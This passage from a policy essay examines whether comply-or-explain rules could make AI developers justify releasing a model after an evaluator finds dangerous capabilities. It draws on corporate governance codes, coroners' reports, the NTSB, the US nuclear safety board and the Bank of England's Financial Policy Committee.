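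OpenAI's investors don't choose its board. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the operating company and can replace them. At the time, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. In early 2025, Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights.

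Founders control the other three companies through shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 52 per cent of Alphabet's votes in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of Meta's. Elon Musk had about 79 per cent of the votes in SpaceX before it took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. These percentages change as companies issue shares, so a drafter should check the latest filings.

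The Code's 20 per cent rule doesn't apply to these American companies, but it helps show how little influence shareholders other than the founders have. The figures in the table are calculated as if every share were voted and the founders supported the board.

| Developer | Who controls the board | Share of the other votes needed for 20 per cent dissent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Investors don't elect the directors |
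| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, through a majority of seats | Other shareholders can't replace the majority |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, about 52% of votes | 42% |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% | 51% |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 79% before the xAI merger | 95% |

Zuckerberg could re-elect a Meta director without any other shareholder's support. More than half of the votes he doesn't control would have to go against that director to reach the level at which a British company should ask its shareholders why they objected.

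A stock market listing doesn't necessarily change this. Alphabet and Meta have been listed on Nasdaq for years, while OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were still private at the end of 2025, when all three were reportedly considering listings. Shareholders in a listed company can sell their shares more easily and usually get more information, but their voting rights still depend on the company's charter.

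The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are better placed than ordinary investors to judge an explanation. Each is a small group with a stated duty to the public and the power to change the board, and each can ask for evidence that the developer keeps secret. However, when OpenAI restructured, the boards of the Foundation and the operating company had almost the same members, so the Foundation would largely be reviewing its own directors' decisions. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

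Formal control may not survive a serious dispute either. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He was back within five days. The dispute showed how hard it can be for directors without a financial stake to overrule people who have one, although it was not about a threshold finding.

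### Investors who gain from the release

Even if investors had the votes and carefully read the explanation for releasing Model A, they might still support the release. In the earlier invented figures, delay costs the developer $100 million and an attack would cost $20 billion. If the release has a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack, the expected harm is $200 million, twice the cost of waiting.

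If the developer would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its shareholders' expected loss is $20 million, and releasing the model still leaves them $80 million better off. An investor could fully agree with the evaluator's report and still vote for the board. In this example, waiting is better for shareholders only if the developer would have to pay for more than half of the damage and could afford to.

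Investors might lose more than the legal bill, because after an attack customers could leave and governments could shut the developer down. But shareholders can't lose more than their investment, however great the harm to other people. Cheffins and Reddy make a similar argument about the Code's newer provisions on employees and society. They find it plausible that shareholders will enforce rules that protect their own returns, but much less plausible that they will enforce rules that benefit others.

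Index funds are a partial exception because they own shares in companies across the economy. If a fund owned the same share of every company, and half of the $20 billion in damage fell on its other holdings, its expected loss on those holdings would equal its share of the $100 million gain from an early release. Such a fund has a financial reason to want the safeguards, but it can't easily sell its shares in the developer, and at a company like Meta the founder can outvote it.

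### Customers, insurers, staff and government buyers

Customers can punish a developer faster than shareholders can, because many could move to a rival model within weeks. They would probably do so if a model leaked their data or kept making mistakes. They have less reason to leave over a missing biological-weapons safeguard, which doesn't make the model worse at writing contracts or code. Stricter user checks might even annoy legitimate customers. A large business could insist in its contract that the developer follow evaluators' findings, but it would be giving up early access to a better model mainly to protect strangers.

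Insurers have a more direct interest, because they would pay some of the claims. They are also used to reading technical evidence and could ask for the confidential test results before agreeing to cover a release. But an insurer cares only about losses its policy covers. With a policy limit of $500 million and a 1 per cent chance of an attack, it expects to lose at most $5 million, even though the expected harm to everyone is $200 million. It could charge a somewhat higher premium, or exclude biological attacks and ignore the explanation. A developer with enough cash could also release the model uninsured unless the law required cover.

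Staff often know more than anyone outside the company. They may have seen the evaluator's full report, and they can tell whether the published explanation leaves something out. They also have leverage, because the company would struggle to replace its best researchers. But many own shares or options, so a successful release makes them richer. OpenAI staff showed how much power employees have when they act together in 2023, when their revolt brought back the chief executive. A safety team that objects to one release is a much smaller group, and its members risk their careers if they object alone.

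Government buyers can also demand evidence that the public can't see, and unlike most customers, they have a duty to protect people who never use the model. A purchasing department could refuse to buy any model released against an evaluator's finding until the developer had answered the evaluator's objections. But governments also want powerful models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the developer prefers. In early 2026 the US Defense Department moved to cut ties with Anthropic after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. A developer that expects its largest government customer to object to caution has little reason to worry about how that customer will react to a weak explanation.

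## Checking explanations through regulators, auditors and courts

Investors, customers and staff can react only to a departure they know about. If a company departs from a provision but reports full compliance, these groups have no explanation to judge and no obvious reason to look for one.

### Claims of full compliance that were wrong

In 2020 the FRC reviewed 100 annual reports, in the first year that all covered companies reported against the 2018 edition of the Code. Fifty-eight companies claimed full compliance, close to the 59 per cent that Grant Thornton found in its larger sample. But the FRC found that 43 of the 58 had departed from Provision 38, on executive pensions, without reporting it. Four companies lacked the formal policy that Provision 36 recommends on how long directors must keep their shares after leaving, and had not declared this either.

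Some of the 43 companies did not fully disclose their pension contributions, so a few may in fact have complied. The pension provision and the nine-year limit on chairs were also new. Grant Thornton found that only 31 of the 48 companies with a chair past nine years had declared a departure from that limit. Some of the other 17 may have read Provision 19 literally, as permitting a short extension with an explanation. That reading would hardly excuse one company, which the FRC sampled but did not name, whose chair had been on the board for more than 20 years.

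The FRC found these cases by reading annual reports against the Code. A report that claims full compliance may also include details that contradict the claim, such as the date the chair joined the board, or a pension contribution of 25 per cent for the chief executive and 10 per cent for staff. Any shareholder could make the same comparison, and a few companies said in 2021 that more than 20 per cent of votes had gone against their pay policy because of unequal pensions. But few readers will check a whole report against 41 provisions, and this method misses any departure that the rest of the report doesn't reveal.

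Companies became more open about pensions the following year. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021), 43 per cent of companies that had not yet aligned their executives' pensions with the workforce's declared this departure from the code, up from 16 per cent. The number declaring it rose from 11 in 2020 to 27 in 2021, so the percentages imply that undeclared cases fell from nearly 60 to about 36. The FRC also found undeclared departures from at least ten other provisions and said that too many companies were "misleading the reader".

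These findings mean that the yearly count of declared departures may not match the number of companies that actually departed from the code. At most 42 companies in the 2020 sample declared a departure, compared with 73 in 2022, and part of that increase probably came from more honest reporting. The later fall to 25 could likewise include some companies that still departed from the code but stopped declaring it.

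More recent evidence is less detailed. In its March 2026 guidance, the FRC reported finding "several" false claims of full compliance but did not say how many. It warned that such claims make readers doubt the rest of the annual report. When it announced its latest review in November, the FRC said that 39 companies had declared departures, but not how many others should have.

### Who can act in Britain

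The FRC publishes the Code but has little power to enforce reporting against it. It has more power when it reviews company accounts. The FRC's *Annual review recognises continued high standards of corporate reporting* (2026) describes "substantive enquiry letters", in which the FRC questions individual companies about their reports. Under the Companies Act 2006, the FRC can also ask a court to order corrections to a company's accounts, strategic report or directors' report. Those powers don't cover the whole annual report, and most reporting against the Code falls outside them. In its yearly governance reviews, the FRC mainly publishes general findings and advice.

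The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has stronger powers, because the duty to declare a departure comes from its Listing Rules. It can fine or publicly censure a company that breaks them, and penalise a director who was knowingly involved. To act on an undeclared departure, it would only need to show that the company departed from a provision and didn't say so, without deciding whether the departure was sensible.

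The FCA does not appear to have fined any company for a false statement of compliance with the Code. It has acted against companies for misleading financial announcements, including the construction company Carillion, which it publicly censured in 2022 after its collapse. It has treated governance statements more gently. Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2020) summarises an FCA review of annual reports for periods ending in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The FCA found some boilerplate that barely changed from year to year, and asked companies to consider whether shareholders could tell how they had applied the principles. When it published these findings, the oldest reports were about four years old.

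Auditors check only part of the compliance statement. Under the 2018 edition of the Code, the Listing Rules required them to review what companies said about Provision 6, on how staff can raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, on audit, risk and internal control. They did not have to review statements about Provisions 19 and 38, on long-serving chairs and pensions. Auditors must also read the rest of the annual report for material inconsistencies with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit, but this does not check compliance with every provision. Even a specific review is no guarantee, since auditors had to review three of the ten provisions on the FRC's 2021 list (24, 26 and 28).

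### The abandoned reform

In April 2018, a few months after Carillion collapsed, the government commissioned Sir John Kingman to review the FRC. He found that it lacked clear statutory authority and was not fit for purpose, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. The government then planned to replace the FRC with a stronger regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority.

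In 2021 the FRC wrote that the change would give it more powers to act against companies that failed to apply the principles or departed from a provision without an effective explanation. The second power would have let it judge companies' reasons for departing as well as find undeclared departures. The planned bill would also have held directors to account for their existing reporting duties, according to ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill*.

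On 19 January 2026 the government dropped these plans. In *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation*, McDougall (2026) told a parliamentary committee that some of the measures would raise costs for business, that audit had improved since Carillion, and that parliamentary time was short. He still intended to put the FRC on a statutory footing "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Board Agenda's *Government kills off audit reform bill* (2026) reported that the FRC welcomed this commitment because it would address gaps in its powers, but that the head of the internal auditors' professional body called the decision to drop the plans "deeply disappointing".

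As of early December 2026, the FRC doesn't have the new powers or a date for getting them. The Department for Business and Trade's autumn consultation, *Modernising corporate reporting*, includes governance but aims to simplify requirements. Stapleton (2026), in *Government confirms it will not move forward with actuarial regulation reform*, reports that on 30 November the Treasury decided against putting actuarial regulation on a statutory basis and kept the FRC's voluntary arrangement. That decision doesn't affect the Code, but it suggests that ministers don't see giving the FRC more legal powers as urgent.

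### False declarations in Germany and Spain

In Germany, shareholders can go to court over a false declaration of compliance with the corporate governance code. Section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act requires the boards of listed companies to declare every year whether they have followed the code and will continue to. Since 2009 they must also give reasons for any departure, which closed the legal gap that Seidl and colleagues' figures reflected.

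The leading case involved Deutsche Bank, which had declared that it followed a recommendation to tell shareholders about conflicts of interest on its supervisory board. The media entrepreneur Leo Kirch was suing the bank over remarks by its former chief executive, Rolf Breuer, who by then chaired that board. The board's report to shareholders did not mention the conflict. In February 2009 the Federal Court of Justice annulled the votes in which shareholders had approved the directors' conduct. It also held that a company must correct its declaration during the year if it stops being true.

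The court has since limited this remedy. A second decision in 2009 confined it to errors that would matter to a reasonable shareholder, and in 2018 the court refused to annul the election of supervisory board members over a faulty declaration. Annulling a vote of approval is embarrassing but has little practical effect, because the vote does not release directors from liability. Under the German system, shareholders can challenge a false declaration without waiting for a regulator, but they generally have to object at the meeting and sue within a month, so a false declaration that comes to light later may escape challenge.

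Spain relies on its securities regulator, the CNMV. Each listed company files a yearly governance report on a standard form. For each of the code's 64 recommendations, the company states that it complies or partly complies, or explains why it does not. A company that wants to hide a departure must therefore give a false answer to a specific question, which is harder to excuse as an oversight than a false blanket claim of compliance. The form also lets the CNMV compare companies and publish compliance figures for the whole market.

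Spanish law allows penalties if a company doesn't file the report or files one with omissions or misleading information. Under the code, investors judge the explanations, although the CNMV has published guidance on writing them and asked companies to improve weak ones. In the Netherlands, a government-appointed committee monitors and reports on compliance but can't penalise companies.

### Whether a regulator should judge the reasons

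Andrew Keay, a company law scholar at the University of Leeds, argued in 2014 that comply or explain needed more regulatory oversight because shareholders were not doing the monitoring that the system relied on. In Board Agenda, Shrives and Brennan proposed a body to monitor the quality of explanations, much as the Financial Reporting Review Panel oversaw companies' accounts.

Defenders of the Code reply that a regulator with the power to reject reasons would turn the provisions into binding rules. An official who had to approve Archie Norman's extension as chair of Marks & Spencer, for example, would face blame if she allowed it and the company later failed, but nobody would notice if she refused and the company ended up with a slightly worse chair. She would therefore tend to refuse, and other companies would learn to comply or to copy reasons she had accepted before.

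Shrives and Brennan share part of this worry, warning that poor explanations could lead to pressure for a "comply-or-else" system, in which companies might misreport their compliance. Whether their proposal avoids such a system depends on what "quality" means. A body that asked a company to supply a missing reason would leave the decision with the board, but one that rejected the reason as unconvincing would in effect be reviewing the decision.

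Strict review of explanations can encourage companies to keep quiet about departures. A company that cares only about money will declare a departure if k, its expected loss from declaring, is less than q × P, where q is the chance of being caught if it stays silent and P is the penalty if caught. Suppose, for illustration, that declaring costs £200,000 in directors' time and trouble with investors, and that the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The penalty then has to exceed £2 million. If a demanding regulator doubles the cost of declaring, the penalty must exceed £4 million or the chance of detection must double. Many boards would report honestly anyway. But in Britain P has been close to zero, so reviewing explanations more strictly without also looking for undeclared departures would favour companies that stay silent.

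The case for reviewing the merits of a decision is stronger for AI developers than for listed companies, because the people at risk can't vote the board out and a regulator that errs towards caution may be preferable to a developer that errs towards release. These are reasons to give someone other than the developer the final decision. Any rule that does this should grant the power explicitly, rather than let a reviewer of explanations gradually acquire a veto.

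### Four checks that leave the decision alone

Without deciding whether a departure was wise, a regulator can check that the explanation exists, is complete and true, and appeared on time.

| Check | What the checker asks | If a chair stays for a tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Did the company declare the departure and give a reason? | Compare the date the chair joined the board with the compliance statement |
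| Completeness | Does the explanation cover every required item? | Look for the provision, the period, the reason and anything else the rule requires |
| Truth | Are its factual statements correct? | Ask for records of the shareholder consultation and the yearly review it describes |
| Timing | Did it appear by the deadline, and did promised updates follow? | Compare the publication date with the deadline, and later reports with any promised end date |

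British practice is strongest at checking that an explanation exists, although the FRC checks only a sample of companies. Timing is its weakest point, because the Listing Rules require explanations only once a year, in the annual report. Norman reached nine years as M&S chair in September 2026, so the formal explanation is not due until M&S reports on the year ending in spring 2027. M&S announced its reasons well in advance, but another company could wait until months after its departure from the code began and still satisfy the rule.

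None of the four checks would stop a board from making a bad decision and explaining it honestly. Checking whether an explanation is true also takes care, because explanations mix facts with opinions. "We consulted our largest shareholders" is a factual claim, while "The board values continuity" is an opinion, but the opinion is still false if the minutes show that the board wanted a new chair and couldn't find one.

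### Applying the checks to a dangerous capability

The FRC can find an undeclared departure in a published annual report, but an outsider may never learn that an evaluator has found a model dangerous. The existence check therefore requires a list of findings that doesn't depend on the developer. The evaluator could notify a regulator as soon as it delivers a finding, giving only the model's name, the threshold, the conclusion and the date. For Model A, the entry would read "biological weapons, crossed, 2 March", which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. The regulator could then look for an explanation when the developer released the model. It would catch almost every silent departure, so even a moderate penalty would deter them.

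Developers could still avoid the list in two ways. They could end an evaluation early when the results looked bad, so the evaluator should register each evaluation when it starts and report any that end early. They could also alter the model slightly and argue that the finding covers only the old version. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether the released model is identical to the tested one. But even a trivial change to the file changes the hash, so the rule must also specify when a finding still applies to a modified model.

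Completeness is harder to check because some of the required material will be secret. The developer would need to write a full explanation and a public version, with a list of everything it removed. Someone with clearance to read both could confirm that the full text covers every required item and that the list of removals is accurate. The checker would also need the evaluator's unredacted report to notice if the explanation left out an awkward result, such as Model A's success with the photographs. A biologist, preferably one who doesn't work for the developer, would need to judge whether each removal is necessary.

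The regulator needs access to the developer's records and systems to check whether the explanation is true. For the developer's trial with novices, it would want the plan written before the trial began and the records of all 40 people, as well as anyone the developer excluded. The claim that the evaluator "relied mainly on written questions" is easier to test, because the regulator can ask the evaluator.

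A checker can use sampling to test the developer's promise that biologists will review flagged conversations within 24 hours. If she picks n flagged conversations at random and finds no late reviews, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true share of late reviews is below about 3/n, or 1 per cent for a sample of 300. She needs only the times when the filter flagged each conversation and a biologist reviewed it, so she doesn't have to read users' messages. To avoid relying only on the developer's logs of those times, she should also send some test conversations and time the response.

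All these statements could be true and the release could still be a mistake. The trial figures would pass the truth check even though 40 people are too few to rule out a large effect. If the developer had written that its trial "showed the model gives no help", the checker could reject that sentence, because so small a trial can't show that. But "we do not think the model supplies hands-on skill" is an opinion, and the checker can test only whether the developer holds it. An internal memo in which the developer's biologists said the opposite would be good evidence that it doesn't, so the checker needs access to such memos as well as the test data.

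Checking timing requires the least confidential information. The regulator needs the dates of the finding, the explanation and the release, along with a record of what the developer has promised for later, such as Model A's trial results by 30 June and its safeguards by 14 July. A yearly deadline like the one in the Listing Rules would be useless for a model that goes on sale two weeks after the finding. The developer should also have to correct an explanation that stops being true, as German companies must with their declarations. If the biologists fall behind in April, for instance, readers shouldn't have to wait until the end of June to find out.

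The public can't repeat checks that rely on secret evidence, so the checker should publish a separate result for each check. For Model A, it might report that the explanation was complete and on time and that the trial figures matched the records, but that it could not confirm the review times because the developer had refused access to the logs. The developer should not be able to stop the checker from publishing that last result.

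## Rules that require an answer to a specific safety finding

The UK Code sets out general practices, whereas an evaluator's finding concerns one model. Some public bodies in Britain and the United States already make findings about particular dangers, under rules that require the recipient to act or say why it won't. Four of these sets of rules have been in force for more than a decade, so there is some record of how recipients behave.

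### Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that were violent, unnatural or of unknown cause. An investigation sometimes uncovers a continuing danger to other people, such as a hospital losing track of test results. If the coroner believes someone should act on the danger, she must report it to a person or organisation with the power to do so. Many reports go to health bodies and government departments, but private companies receive them too.

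The recipient of a coroner's prevention of future deaths report has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, part of the official guidance for coroners, requires the reply either to describe the action taken or planned, with a timetable, or to explain why the recipient proposes none. The coroner identifies the concern but may not prescribe the remedy, and can't withdraw a report that turns out to rest on a mistake. A recipient that thinks the coroner got the facts wrong has to say so in its reply. The Chief Coroner normally publishes the report and the reply under the *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026).

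Nobody judges the replies, and coroners have no power to chase a missing one or ask for more detail in a vague one. They can only pass a poor reply to someone who might find it useful, such as a regulator. There is no penalty for failing to reply, but since the end of 2024 the Chief Coroner has named recipients that don't. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026), a law firm's review of the policy, reports that she hoped this "badge of dishonour" would prompt them to answer.

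It may be working. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports from most of 2024 that are missing replies, 12 from the first half of 2025, 9 from the second half, and 3 from the first half of 2026. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025*, and at that rate 3 is about 1 per cent of the reports issued in half a year. For 2024 as a whole, Clyde & Co put the number of reports with a reply outstanding at 16 out of 713, or about 2 per cent.

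Researchers outside the courts have found much worse figures. According to Patient Safety Learning, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found that 28 per cent of reports over about 12 years (1,495) had received no response and another 14 per cent had received only some of the responses due. The law firm Hill Dickinson cites research on maternal deaths in which 62 per cent of reports received no response (*The limits of PFD Reports*).

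Part of the gap is probably due to responses that were sent but not published. In one set of 99 cases involving medicines, the judiciary's website had responses for 28 per cent, but researchers who wrote to the organisations obtained at least one response in 70 per cent. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* allows for this, reporting that fewer than half of recipients had responded "or have had their responses published". The older figures also cover years in which nobody named the recipients who did not respond.

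Private firms may reply less often than public bodies, but the evidence is limited. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, a study of coroners' reports about blood-thinning drugs, found that health service bodies had answered 60 of the 118 reports they received. One of four private companies and one of nine care homes had answered. Most of the names on the Chief Coroner's lists are public bodies, but the lists also include the question-and-answer website Quora and the Boomtown music festival.

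A reply can also be worthless. Baker and colleagues read 210 responses to 214 reports on mental health deaths between 2010 and 2020. According to the summary in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, some organisations gave generic answers that did not address the coroner's concern, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, or blamed someone else. All of these would count as responses in the figures above. No official body checks whether recipients take the action they promise, so although the record shows roughly how many answer, it contains almost no information on how many act.

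### The Energy Secretary and the nuclear safety board

The US Department of Energy runs the country's nuclear weapons plants and largely regulates their safety itself. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give the department independent advice. The Board can't order the department to act, but the Energy Secretary has to publicly accept or reject each of the Board's recommendations.

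Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft of each recommendation at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary has 45 days from publication to respond, according to the Board's *About Board Recommendations*. If the Secretary rejects any part of the recommendation, the Board must reaffirm or revise it. The Secretary then makes a final decision and sends it to Congress along with the reasons.

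Under the U.S. Code, a Secretary who considers a recommendation impracticable on budget grounds, or thinks it would disrupt the supply of nuclear weapons, must report that to the President as well as to Congress. If the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, the President, rather than the Secretary who runs the plants, decides whether to accept the recommendation.

In 2019, the Board recommended better protection for workers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina against fires, explosions and other accidents that could release tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (Leone, 2019) reports that the department rejected the recommendation that September. The department argued that existing protections and work already under way were adequate. The Board reaffirmed its recommendation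 in December.

By then the two sides also disagreed about whether the Board had the authority to make the recommendation. Most of the people at risk were the department's own employees and contractors, and the Board feared that this was the real reason for the refusal. If workers didn't count as part of the public, the department could disregard a finding about them even if it was sound. Congress settled much of that question the same month, when it amended the law to specify that the Board's mission covers workers. It also gave the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities and information.

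In June 2020 the department sent Congress its required report, which again avoided a legal fight over the Board's authority, according to *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (Leone, 2020). The procedure had forced the department to defend its rejection of the recommendation twice and had given Congress a reason to clarify the law, but the department did not reverse its decision.

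Neither the Board nor the department seems to publish a count of rejections. At least two other recommendations went through the same procedure, which means the Secretary had rejected all or part of each. One concerned how the department defines adequate protection for the public and workers (*DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010–1* (2011)), and the other its nuclear safety rules (Department of Energy's *Report to Congress* (2021)). The Board issued about a dozen recommendations between 2010 and 2023, so roughly a quarter were rejected at least in part. A rejected recommendation can still lead to change. The department rewrote its main standard for safety analyses in 2014, after the dispute over adequate protection.

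### Replies to the National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent future ones. Since 1967 it has issued over 15,800 recommendations to government agencies, manufacturers, airlines, railways and others, but it cannot enforce them.

Only some recipients of NTSB safety recommendations have a legal duty to reply. The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations* requires the Transportation Secretary to give a formal written response within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the limit to 30 days for urgent recommendations and requires the department's agencies to send regular updates on open ones. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks all other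 recipients to meet the same deadlines.

The NTSB then grades the reply. The main grades are acceptable and unacceptable, and each recommendation is also either open or closed. "Open, acceptable" means the recipient has a plan that would satisfy the NTSB once completed. "Open, unacceptable" means the NTSB disagrees with the answer or thinks progress is too slow, and is still pressing the recipient to act. The NTSB closes a recommendation as unacceptable when it concludes that further argument is pointless.

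Two of the other grades in the NTSB's *Status Explanation* allow for the recipient's own judgment. The NTSB assigns "Acceptable alternate action" when a recipient met the objective another way. It mostly uses "Reconsidered" when a recipient rejected the recommendation and persuaded the NTSB that it was right to do so, for instance because the proposed change wouldn't work or would create new problems.

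When the NTSB grades answers, it catches some that would pass at a glance. In 2021 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to tell its inspectors about an accident and to stress its guidance on airlines going through upheavals such as mergers. The FAA replied that it had described the accident in a daily broadcast to staff and considered the matter closed. The NTSB pointed out that the broadcast predated the recommendation and hadn't stressed the guidance. In another case, the US Coast Guard said its updated policies on testing civilian staff after accidents fulfilled a recommendation from 2012. The NTSB read the policies and found that they didn't require tests for alcohol.

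Both exchanges appear in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. By law, the report sets out each recommendation to the Transportation Department or Coast Guard that the NTSB closed as unacceptable that year, with the recipient's answer next to the NTSB's reply. Readers can compare the two without looking up the correspondence.

### What an 82 per cent acceptance rate means

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) reports that the agency's acceptance rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 per cent in every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate probably varies so little because each year's figure covers all recommendations since 1967, which would also hide any recent change.

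Archived figures show that the NTSB had closed 3,090 of its recommendations to the FAA as acceptable and 659 as unacceptable. Another 264 were open with an acceptable plan, and 94 were open with an unacceptable response. The acceptance rate is therefore (3,090 + 264) / (3,090 + 264 + 659 + 94), or 81.7 per cent. This rate counts an acceptable plan as a success and leaves out recommendations still awaiting a first reply. Of all 4,429 recommendations issued to the FAA, 70 per cent had been closed as acceptable, though some of the rest were still in progress.

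The rate also leaves out 148 recommendations that the NTSB reconsidered. It closed 659 others as unacceptable, so it gave way in about 18 per cent of the combined 807. The share in which the FAA won the argument was smaller, because some of the 148 had gone to the wrong recipient or to one that already complied. The NTSB was not necessarily right about all the rest. A body that sometimes concedes in public gives recipients a reason to argue their case properly.

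More recent numbers depend on what is counted. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 per cent, though its web page *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 and 9 for the same year. For the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard alone, the annual report counts 36 closed as acceptable and 7 as unacceptable. It also lists 197 still open with an unacceptable response, including 60 at the FAA and 62 at the highway safety agency. The success rate covers only closed recommendations, so these don't lower it, however long they stay open.

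Journalists who counted differently reached harsher conclusions. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly 25 per cent of recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. A journalism centre found that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on just five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The railroad agency's archived acceptance rate was 76 per cent.

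### Recommendations from the Financial Policy Committee

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. It can make recommendations to two regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the latter of which supervises banks and insurers. Section 9Q of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Committee attach a comply-or-explain duty to these recommendations. The regulator must then act "as soon as reasonably practicable", or tell the Committee to what extent it has not acted and why.

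The Committee cannot use this power to tell a regulator how to treat a particular firm. Its findings concern a specific risk, such as too much mortgage debt, so they are narrower than a provision of the UK Code but broader than an evaluator's finding about one model.

In June 2014 the Committee recommended that mortgage lenders make no more than 15 per cent of their new loans at 4.5 times the borrower's income or above. The PRA had a rule in force by October, and the FCA issued guidance to the firms it supervised. In July 2025, when the limit had begun to look too rigid, the Committee recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15 per cent as long as the market as a whole did not, and the regulators acted on that too.

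There is no official count of how often either regulator has explained instead of complying, and neither appears ever to have formally refused. But a regulator with a serious objection can raise it before the vote, because the heads of both regulators sit on the Committee, and the Governor of the Bank chairs both the Committee and the body that runs the PRA. This makes the lack of formal refusals less impressive. For some measures, including certain limits on mortgage lending, the Committee can also issue a binding direction, so a refusal might not achieve much.

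The duty to explain may matter less than these relationships. After pension funds' borrowing strategies helped cause a crisis in the government bond market in 2022, the Committee recommended in March 2023 that the Pensions Regulator set minimum levels of resilience. The regulator had no comply-or-explain duty, yet it published guidance within weeks. Under a similar rule, the Committee itself must give reasons if it proposes not to follow the Treasury's yearly recommendations, as the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability* notes.

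### The four regimes side by side

| | Coroners' reports | Nuclear safety board | NTSB | Financial Policy Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An investigation of a death reveals a risk of further deaths | The Board decides a weapons facility needs a change to protect people adequately | An accident investigation or safety study | A risk to the financial system |
| Deadline for a reply | 56 days | 45 days from publication | 90 days, or 30 if urgent; a legal duty only for the Transportation Secretary, at 90 days | As soon as reasonably practicable |
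| What is published | Report, reply and names of those who don't reply | Recommendation, reply, final decision and reasons | Recommendation, grade and progress | Recommendation and later progress, in the Committee's records and reports |
| Who judges the answer | Nobody | The Board, which can reaffirm | The NTSB | The Committee |
| What follows a refusal | Nothing further from the coroner | A second decision and a report to Congress | A poor grade; the NTSB may keep pressing | Written reasons; a binding direction is possible on some matters |
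| Numbers | Replies missing for 2% of 2024 reports, or 28% over about 12 years on another count; no count of action | At least 3 of about 12 rejected in whole or part since 2010 | About 82% acceptable up to 2008, counting plans | No known refusal; no official count |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A letter saying "we have noted your concerns" counts as a reply to a coroner's report, but the NTSB would mark it unacceptable.

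### What goes with action

In the regimes with better records, someone keeps following up on the finding. The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes it, which usually takes several years, and it pursued the Coast Guard over alcohol tests for 13 years. A coroner's involvement ends when the report is sent. Coroners set a stricter deadline for replies than the NTSB does, 56 days rather than 90, so a short deadline probably helps more with getting a reply than with getting the recipient to make changes.

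Asking for a specific action also helps. The NTSB asks for a particular order to be rewritten or part to be replaced, and anyone can check whether that happened. Coroners are allowed to describe only the problem, which leaves room for the generic answers that Baker and colleagues found. The drawback of specific requests is that an outsider can identify a real danger but propose the wrong remedy. The NTSB deals with this by accepting alternatives, which made up 525 of the FAA's 3,090 acceptable closures, or 17 per cent.

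Recipients in two of the regimes learn of the finding early. The Energy Secretary sees a draft, and the financial regulators help write the recommendation. Early access means errors can be removed before anyone has taken a public position, but recipients can also get findings dropped merely because they dislike them. An outside body that only recommends what the recipient has already agreed to will see all its recommendations accepted but have little influence. The Energy Department has rejected some of the nuclear safety board's recommendations, which is at least a sign that the board sometimes asks for things the department doesn't want to do.

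This comparison doesn't prove that any one feature of a regime leads recipients to act, since the four regimes differ in many ways, including who receives the findings. The Energy Department, the FAA and the financial regulators have budgets and reputations to protect, but they don't lose sales when they comply. Private companies sometimes act on findings even when they have no duty to. After a seaplane crash in Washington State killed ten people in 2022, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual as the NTSB had recommended. But the change cost it little, and no aircraft maker wants a second crash with the same cause, whereas an AI developer told to delay its main product would have far more to lose by complying.

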